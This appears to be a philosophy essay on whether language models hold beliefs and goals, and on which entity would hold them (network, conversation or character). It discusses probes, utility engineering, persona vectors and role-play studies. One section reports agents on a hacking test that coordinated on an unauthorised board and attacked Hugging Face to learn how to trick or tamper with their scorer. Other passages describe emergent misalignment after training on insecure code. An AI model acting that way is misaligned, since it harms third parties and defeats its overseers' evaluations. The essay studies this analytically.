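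If the map is the model's own, this matters for attributing goals, because an agent is still pursuing a goal when it heads efficiently for where it wrongly thinks the goal is. The figure needs some caution, though, because a grid offers only four moves and often two of them are equally good, so many mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by accident. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent for the reconstructed one. If the probes had recovered exactly what the model was acting on, its moves should have fitted the reconstructed grid better. Arghal and colleagues think the probes lost information by settling on a single position for the goal when the model represents a blurred area.

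They also trained probes to recover the next ten moves at once. Before the model had reasoned in writing, the best probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent. Guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand attempts, but routes often continue in the same direction for several squares, so a simple rule such as "repeat the last move" would also beat guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5 per cent, but sequences of five or more moves became harder to recover.

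None of this shows that the model used the map. The researchers replaced vectors with ones from a grid where the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the tokens of the grid or just before the chosen move. Replacing vectors in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. By Harding's standards, the vectors the probes read carry information about the goal, but nobody has yet shown that they steer the model towards it.

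### Preferences across tasks

A standing preference should affect a model's choices whatever the model is doing. Mazeika and colleagues claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that large models have many such preferences and that these form a system. They had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checked whether a utility function could account for the choices. Such a function gives each outcome a number, and the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

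Numbers can represent a model's preferences only if those preferences are consistent. If a model prefers a park to a library, a library to a swimming pool, and a swimming pool to a park, no three numbers can represent its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles consistently. If a park is worth 10 and getting nothing is worth 0, a 50% chance of a park should be worth 5. They found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable. They conclude that modern models have value systems that nobody designed, and that training that adjusts only outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

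Critics object that these preferences shift with the wording of the question. The 82 models, for example, changed their choices sharply between two equivalent descriptions of a group vote. A model's preferences can fit a utility function under each wording and still change between wordings. Suppose that when asked what a town should build, a model ranks the park above the library and the library above the pool. When asked what the town should cut, it names the park first and the library second. The answers to each question fit a utility function perfectly, but the two functions rank the three projects in opposite orders. Coherence under one wording therefore doesn't show that the preference belongs to the model rather than to the combination of model and question.

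Capable models may well be more stable across wordings too, as they largely were in Smolin and Wilder's tests of thresholds. But a preference that a model states in a questionnaire might not affect anything else it does. If the delivery model always ranks saving fuel above saving time when asked, we would still need to check whether it chooses slower routes that use less fuel when nobody has mentioned fuel.

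States other than preferences can influence what a model does across many tasks. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its behaviour, including behaviour that matters for safety. Each represents the broad concept of an emotion, not just a particular word for it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that such representations might develop because training pushes models to act like a character with human characteristics, and models are known to form general internal representations of the concepts behind their actions.

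These emotion vectors can affect behaviour without being goals. If amplifying a vector for desperation made the delivery model ignore speed limits, the model would still be heading for Weir Street but would accept more risk to get there. Editing a vector for the goal itself should change the destination. The emotion vectors also don't show that a model feels anything, since a novelist's brain presumably represents despair while she writes about a desperate man, whether or not she feels it. So they wouldn't satisfy someone who defines desire by a disposition to feel pleasure. But they do complicate the interpretationist's task, because the same goal may lead to different actions depending on which of these vectors is active.

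### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Recent models seem far more persistent than the ones that didn't measure a block twice. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large number of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which an agent proves it has solved a task by obtaining a piece of text called a flag. According to Cheung, the makers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are accidentally impossible, and OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent. About 1,200 of the agents came to use an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

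The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to reports that the agents broke in because they "wanted" to find an answer key. The reports gave the wrong motive. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. According to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents most often wrote that they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wrote that they were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and shared infrastructure.

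By then the agents had a general method of cheating, which they had found within hours. But they had wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. They called agents that had seen a flag obtained by cheating "poisoned".

The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends the description "they wanted to learn how they were scored" on the grounds that it predicts what the agents would have done in other circumstances, whatever is going on inside them. Suppose someone had given every agent a complete answer key. Agents that wanted the answers, which is the rejected motive, would have had no further reason to attack anyone. Agents that wanted information about the scorer would have carried on. This is close to what happened, since the agents could already produce the flags. Now suppose someone had shown them that the scorer checked only the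 flag and not how they got it. Agents that wanted to learn about the scorer should then have stopped and submitted their flags. If they had attacked Hugging Face anyway, the description would have been wrong.

Attributing a goal to the agents therefore predicts more than attributing a desire to fall to an apple, which predicts only that it falls. The prediction also depends on the agents' false belief about the scorer. An observer who knew exactly how the scorer worked, but not what the agents took it to do, would have expected them to submit their flags as soon as they had them. The Korea Times compares the agents to a virus, which has complex and coordinated effects on the body although nobody thinks that it wants anything. The two differ because biochemistry predicts what a virus does very well, and because the agents changed their behaviour after misreading a paper, which no virus has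 done. The newspaper is right that the agents' behaviour doesn't require them to feel loyalty or fear death. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing intent, emotion or desire to something that isn't human, but evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

It is harder to say why the agents wanted the information. Many of their actions fit the goal of passing their own tasks. But some agents recruited others to end their runs deliberately, so that the collective could learn how the scorer responded, and some risked failing their own tasks to try out a method. The goal of passing their own tasks doesn't by itself explain these sacrifices. Perhaps those agents had the goal of helping the group, or perhaps they simply did what other agents asked in their messages.

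The evidence also comes largely from the agents' own written reasoning, which can affect behaviour without explaining it correctly. Venkatesh Rao illustrates this with Cutie, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that runs a power station perfectly because it believes "the Master" demands it. That belief may be essential to what Cutie does, but it is a false account of why the station works. Similarly, an agent that writes "I need to understand the scorer" may rely on that sentence to organise its next steps, even if the sentence doesn't describe what led it to join. Researchers could rerun an agent from just before it joined, replace the sentence with a different reason, and see whether it still went ahead. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The investigation by METR and Redwood covered mainly what happened between 7 and 13 July.

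The design of the test does not fully explain the incident. The impossible tasks explain why looking for ways around the scorer seemed worthwhile, but only if something in the agents was directed at getting past it. METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, despite their efforts to mislead the scorer.

### Habit, instructions and role play

Someone can accept all the facts about the incident and still deny that the agents had goals. They could say that training had rewarded persistence, so the agents kept trying only out of habit, much as a person may keep checking an empty letterbox.

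Psychologists use a test called devaluation to tell habits from goals in animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants any, and give it the lever again. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit, because it is not responding to the food's loss of value. The useless key in the grid world was rather like the unwanted food, and by that standard GPT-OSS-20B's detours were partly habit. A similar test for the Hugging Face agents would be to tell them halfway through that nobody was going to count the scores. If they had only learned to persist, they would carry on.

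However, a habit of persistence doesn't explain what the agents persisted in. They could have kept attacking their original tasks or submitting flags, but many investigated the scorer, which made sense only given their mistaken idea about it. One could add habits of investigating scorers and worrying about evidence of cheating. With enough of these habits, the account would fit what happened, but it would be as hard to use for predicting the agents' next step as a description of the weights.

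The agents were following OpenAI's instructions to obtain flags, but that doesn't show that they lacked the goal of obtaining them. A system can pursue a goal that someone else gave it, as the courier does when she delivers to the addresses she is given. OpenAI also didn't mention Hugging Face in the instructions. The agents had to find those means themselves, which distinguishes a persistent goal from a prompted one. The fact that they were following instructions is a much better reason to limit conclusions about their standing preferences. Nothing in the incident suggests that the same models would take an interest in scorers or Hugging Face if someone asked them to plan a delivery.

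In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that the word "goal" is misleading. He says that evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and are tied to a sense of self and to self-preservation, whereas digital systems have programmed goals that are short-sighted, narrow and dependent on context. The agents that ended their own runs are evidence for his view on self-preservation. But agents that worked together for days and kept inventing new methods weren't short-sighted or narrow in any ordinary sense. Their behaviour is consistent with a kind of goal that Boudry's contrast leaves out, one that a system pursues flexibly until the task ends and then no longer has.

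The agents may also have been playing a role. Their talk of a "collective" and of sacrifice could have come from the many stories about rebels and rogue machines in their training text. If so, changing the tone of the message board should have changed what they did, even if the information about the scorer stayed the same. That change would show that the story influenced which goal they pursued, but not that they had no goal, because an agent that plays a hacker convincingly for several days still has to find things out, notice when a method fails and try another. The goal might then belong to the character rather than to the model that produces it.

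## Whose beliefs and goals would they be?

Suppose a haulage firm asks the delivery model to argue that the Mill Lane bridge can carry lorries, and in a separate conversation a residents' group asks it to argue that lorries would damage the bridge. The model argues both cases with equal confidence. If both texts express one believer's beliefs, that believer contradicts itself. Perhaps the model believes neither claim and wrote what each customer asked for. It might also believe one and argue the other out of duty, as a barrister would. Or each conversation may have its own believer, and neither believer should be called "the model".

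The same problem arises for goals. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs so that the others could learn from the result. If each run was a separate agent, this was a sacrifice, but if the agent was a single network behind all the runs, it lost very little. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem in *Where is the Mind?*. They point out that even people who think a model's beliefs are only a useful fiction face it, because they still have to decide which outputs belong to the same fictional mind.

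### A performance without an actor

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus published the essay "Simulators", which described a base model as able to generate a vast range of characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. A simple chatbot starts from a hidden text that introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, such as a helpful assistant. The model then continues the dialogue as that speaker would. Each new message adds to the description, so a user can push the model into a different role without meaning to.

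On this view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator behind it has none, "not even simulated versions". In the bridge case, the model played a supporter of the lorries and then an opponent, but had no view of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it doesn't choose a character in advance. Their example is a game in which a chatbot has to "think of" an object while a person asks yes-or-no questions. If the person gives up and asks for the answer several times over, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. Someone who had really thought of an object would keep naming the same one. (They add that a chatbot could easily fix this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue, which many current models could do in their reasoning.)

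The comparison with acting fits only partly, though. An actor playing Othello thinks that Desdemona is faithful and that the dagger is blunt. We say that he doesn't share Othello's beliefs because he has beliefs of his own that conflict with them. If the simulator has no beliefs, there is no such conflict, and it is unclear what "only playing a believer" contrasts with.

One of Shanahan's own examples also suggests that the information behind a chatbot's answers belongs to the network. A chatbot whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as playing a knowledgeable person in 2018, not as a false belief held in good faith. But the same network could play someone in 2015 who names Germany, and it couldn't reliably play someone in 2023 who names Argentina. All its characters depend on the same information,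 so this mistake comes from the network whichever character it is playing.

### Does the actor know better?

If a network has beliefs of its own, they should persist when it plays a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this, mainly on Llama 3.3, by having the model play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For Darwin, they wrote 120 false statements that he would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, and 120 on similar topics that he would have rejected. They did the same for the others. They scored the statements with a truth probe like Marks and Tegmark's, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

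A prompt alone made the model claim to be the character every time. Training on 300 answers in character also made its opinions more convincing, but raised the scores of falsehoods from the character's period by only 0.05. The researchers also had the trained model assert one of these falsehoods and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the falsehood 14 per cent of the time, but stood by true statements the character would also have accepted 65 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just giving in to pressure. It often withdrew the falsehood while still speaking as the character.

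In a more thorough method, the researchers wrote a description of each character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. This model defended the period falsehoods 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them in 70 per cent of related questions. The falsehoods' probe scores rose by about 0.12, still far below the score of a typical truth. With a shallow role, then, Llama stops playing the part when someone seriously asks. After the deeper training, its behaviour fits the character's beliefs much better, although the probe scores suggest that the internal change is only partial.

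Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran an experiment closer to the bridge case. They gave Gemma 3 a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and used a probe to see which answers the network represented as factual. For questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the representations flipped back and forth as the model took each side. They had trained the probe partly on a game in which the model had to give the opposite of the real answer, so that it wouldn't simply detect the expected reply.

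In another script, the model praised the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general factual questions. When the user openly asked for a science fiction story, the representations changed much less.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role play, not changes of belief. Yet Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that role play was shallow because the representations hardly moved. If both results count as role play, the label doesn't predict what happens inside the network. Differences between the experiments may explain part of the conflict, since Lampinen's team used whole conversations and Sturgeon's used prompts or training. Where the vectors were read seems to matter less, since Sturgeon's team got similar results whether the statements were in the user's message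 or the model's own reply. Anyone who says that a model is only role-playing belief should specify beforehand what result would show that it had begun to believe.

On the barrister reading, the model should give the same answer in both conversations if someone sincerely asks whether the bridge is safe for lorries. If it instead stands by the case it argued in each conversation and plans routes accordingly, there is no sign that it holds a single view behind both.

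### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen and colleagues, in research from Anthropic, introduced a way to find directions inside a network that correspond to character traits. They called these directions persona vectors. The method works as follows:

1. Describe a trait, such as sycophancy, in ordinary language.
2. Have the model answer questions under prompts that encourage the trait, then under prompts that discourage it.
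3. Average the activation vectors for each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first.

If the averages were (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, the persona vector would be v = (4, 0). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, an activation vector of (2, 3) becomes (4, 3), and the model shows more of the trait. A negative α suppresses the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends this as a possible remedy when further training has had unwanted effects on a model's character. Researchers can also measure how strongly a vector is active without changing it. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), this measurement helps indicate whether the model is about to express the trait.

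Training can move a model along these directions by accident. After researchers trained models on code with security flaws, the models gave violent advice and expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a similar experiment, a model learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and afterwards said it would invite Hitler to dinner. Training on that command can't plausibly have taught the model whom to invite. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the network already contained what it needed to play a malicious character, and that training made this character active. In the simplest case, the trained weights add the same αv to every activation vector, as steering does.

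This kind of change can affect more than tone. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, its probe scores for falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28, far more than its scores for Darwin's errors did. The model defended false statements 56 per cent of the time and true ones 35 per cent of the time.

Persona vectors are features of the network, but they are evidence against treating the network as a single believer with one set of goals. The same weights can produce both a helpful assistant and a malicious character. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, which found a direction that indicates how much a model likes a task. This direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to phishing emails when the assistant is active, but strongly to phishing when the malicious character is active. The network therefore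 uses one mechanism to rank tasks, and the ranking depends on which character is active.

This makes the character a better candidate for having the goals, though the character may be only a temperament. A few drinks can make a shy man talkative with everyone he meets, but he is still the same man. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became rude and impulsive after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but people normally consider him the same person, partly because he kept his memories. A character that appears halfway through a conversation also has access to everything said earlier. Persona vectors don't determine whether the character is a new subject or the old one in a new mood.

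### One conversation, one believer

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of one conversation, and he attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to it. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the network as the holder of these attitudes partly because it behaves too differently across conversations to have coherent beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since a server in New York may handle one message and a server in Texas the next. The network can change during a conversation too, for example when a company's software passes a hard question to a reasoning model. Chalmers holds that the thread continues as long as each new network inherits the conversation so far.

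Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a similar view on interpretationist grounds. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary, they argue that a set of beliefs and desires can predict a single instance's behavior well, but that no single set predicts what a network will do everywhere. On this view, each instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. Each instance was therefore trying to help its customer, which explains both texts about the bridge without attributing either claim to anyone.

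The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation is too disconnected to contain a lasting mind, because each step is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only the text continues. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also passes on the results of earlier computation. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the token at position 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end its line with "rabbit" reached the later words of the line in this way. If another network took over after "His hunger", it would have to reread the text and might plan a different ending.

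They also tested whether such links keep a character going. They took a conversation in which a Qwen3 model had come to claim that it was conscious, and edited the stored vectors from its past replies to move them towards those of the usual assistant. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the stored vectors affected how the model described itself.

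Birch can still reply that, unless someone edits the vectors, they contain nothing the network couldn't recompute from the text. When a second server running the same network takes over a conversation, it recomputes the vectors and gets nearly identical ones. The continuity therefore depends on both the text and a particular set of weights. This gives representationalists, at least, a reason to side with Beckmann and Butlin against Chalmers and treat a change of network as a change of believer.

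Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They think a character arises between the user and the network, as each anticipates what the other will say. They argue that such a character plausibly has beliefs by Dennett's standard. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't meet that standard. Neither does a queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, because the human players' beliefs and aims already explain what she does.

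The same reasoning might exclude some chatbot characters. If Llama plays Darwin but drops the claim that the aether exists when challenged, a single believer playing a part is a better explanation than the Darwin character having its own beliefs. If deeper training makes it defend the claim and reason from it, the character's beliefs explain more. Keeling and Street's account also fits a chat better than it fits the delivery model, which may read a notice and send out a van without talking to anyone.

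Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance, meaning one network's part in one conversation, over the older candidates. But they add two more that they think are serious rivals:

- **Instance-persona:** a mind is the stretch of a conversation in which one character is active. When the assistant turns into a self-described conscious being, a new mind begins.
- **Model-persona:** a mind is the machinery in a network that produces a given character, in every conversation where that character appears. A user who loses an account and coaxes the same character out of the network again has found the same mind.

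The second proposal depends on characters having fairly sharp boundaries. The evidence comes mostly from a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activation vectors for each. In Gemma 2, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles, and the main one ran from assistant-like roles such as librarian to ghosts and demons. Having so few directions makes the space simpler but doesn't divide it into separate characters. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three stable regions: the assistant, the malicious character and the one that claims to be conscious.

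### Which contradictions disappear

The table gives the number of believers that each view implies in three situations.

| What has the beliefs | Two chats with the assistant | One chat, new network takes over | One chat, character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One | Two | One |
| Thread (Chalmers) | Two | One | One |
| Virtual instance | Two | Two | One |
| Character in the conversation (Keeling and Street) | Two | One | Two, presumably |
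| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
| Model-persona | One | Two | Two |

The texts about lorries came from two chats. On the four views that count a different believer in each chat, the texts are at most a disagreement between the two. On the network and model-persona views, a single believer wrote the texts, but it may have been arguing a case, as a barrister does, without believing everything it wrote.

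Now suppose that nobody assigned a side. One conversation contains the council's notice that the bridge is closed, so the model sends vans north. Another contains news that the bridge has reopened, so there it sends them across. The barrister reading no longer helps, because in each conversation the model acts on what it says. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case and compare it to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who changes her mind has given up the old belief, whereas the model is sending vans both ways at once. Even if the model-persona view is correct, a manager who wants to predict a van's route has to know which conversation its directions come from.

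If each conversation is a separate believer, the Dutch books that Filbry and colleagues found across conversations are no more irrational than two bookmakers offering different odds. But they also found Dutch books within single conversations, and those are contradictions on every view in the table unless the character changed partway through.

We could remove inconsistencies between answers by counting a new believer for each answer. But then we couldn't use a belief to predict anything beyond the answer that led us to attribute it, which is why Goldstein and Lederman warn against dividing the system into too many believers. Smolin and Wilder's tests also showed that, for the strongest models, separate conversations agree more than this approach would suggest. Anyone who treats each conversation as a separate believer has to explain this agreement by what the conversations share, such as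 the weights and the assistant character.

Different beliefs and goals may therefore belong to different things. The delivery model's general knowledge of lorries is available in every conversation, so it is natural to attribute it to the network. Its belief that Mill Lane is closed lasts only as long as the conversation that contains the notice. The wish to please whoever is asking seems to come with the assistant character, and might vanish if the character changed. Jones and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Butlin cite, similarly argue that the right way to count language models depends on the context. If they are right, anyone who reports that a model contradicts itself also needs to specify whether the two answers came from the same network, conversation and character.
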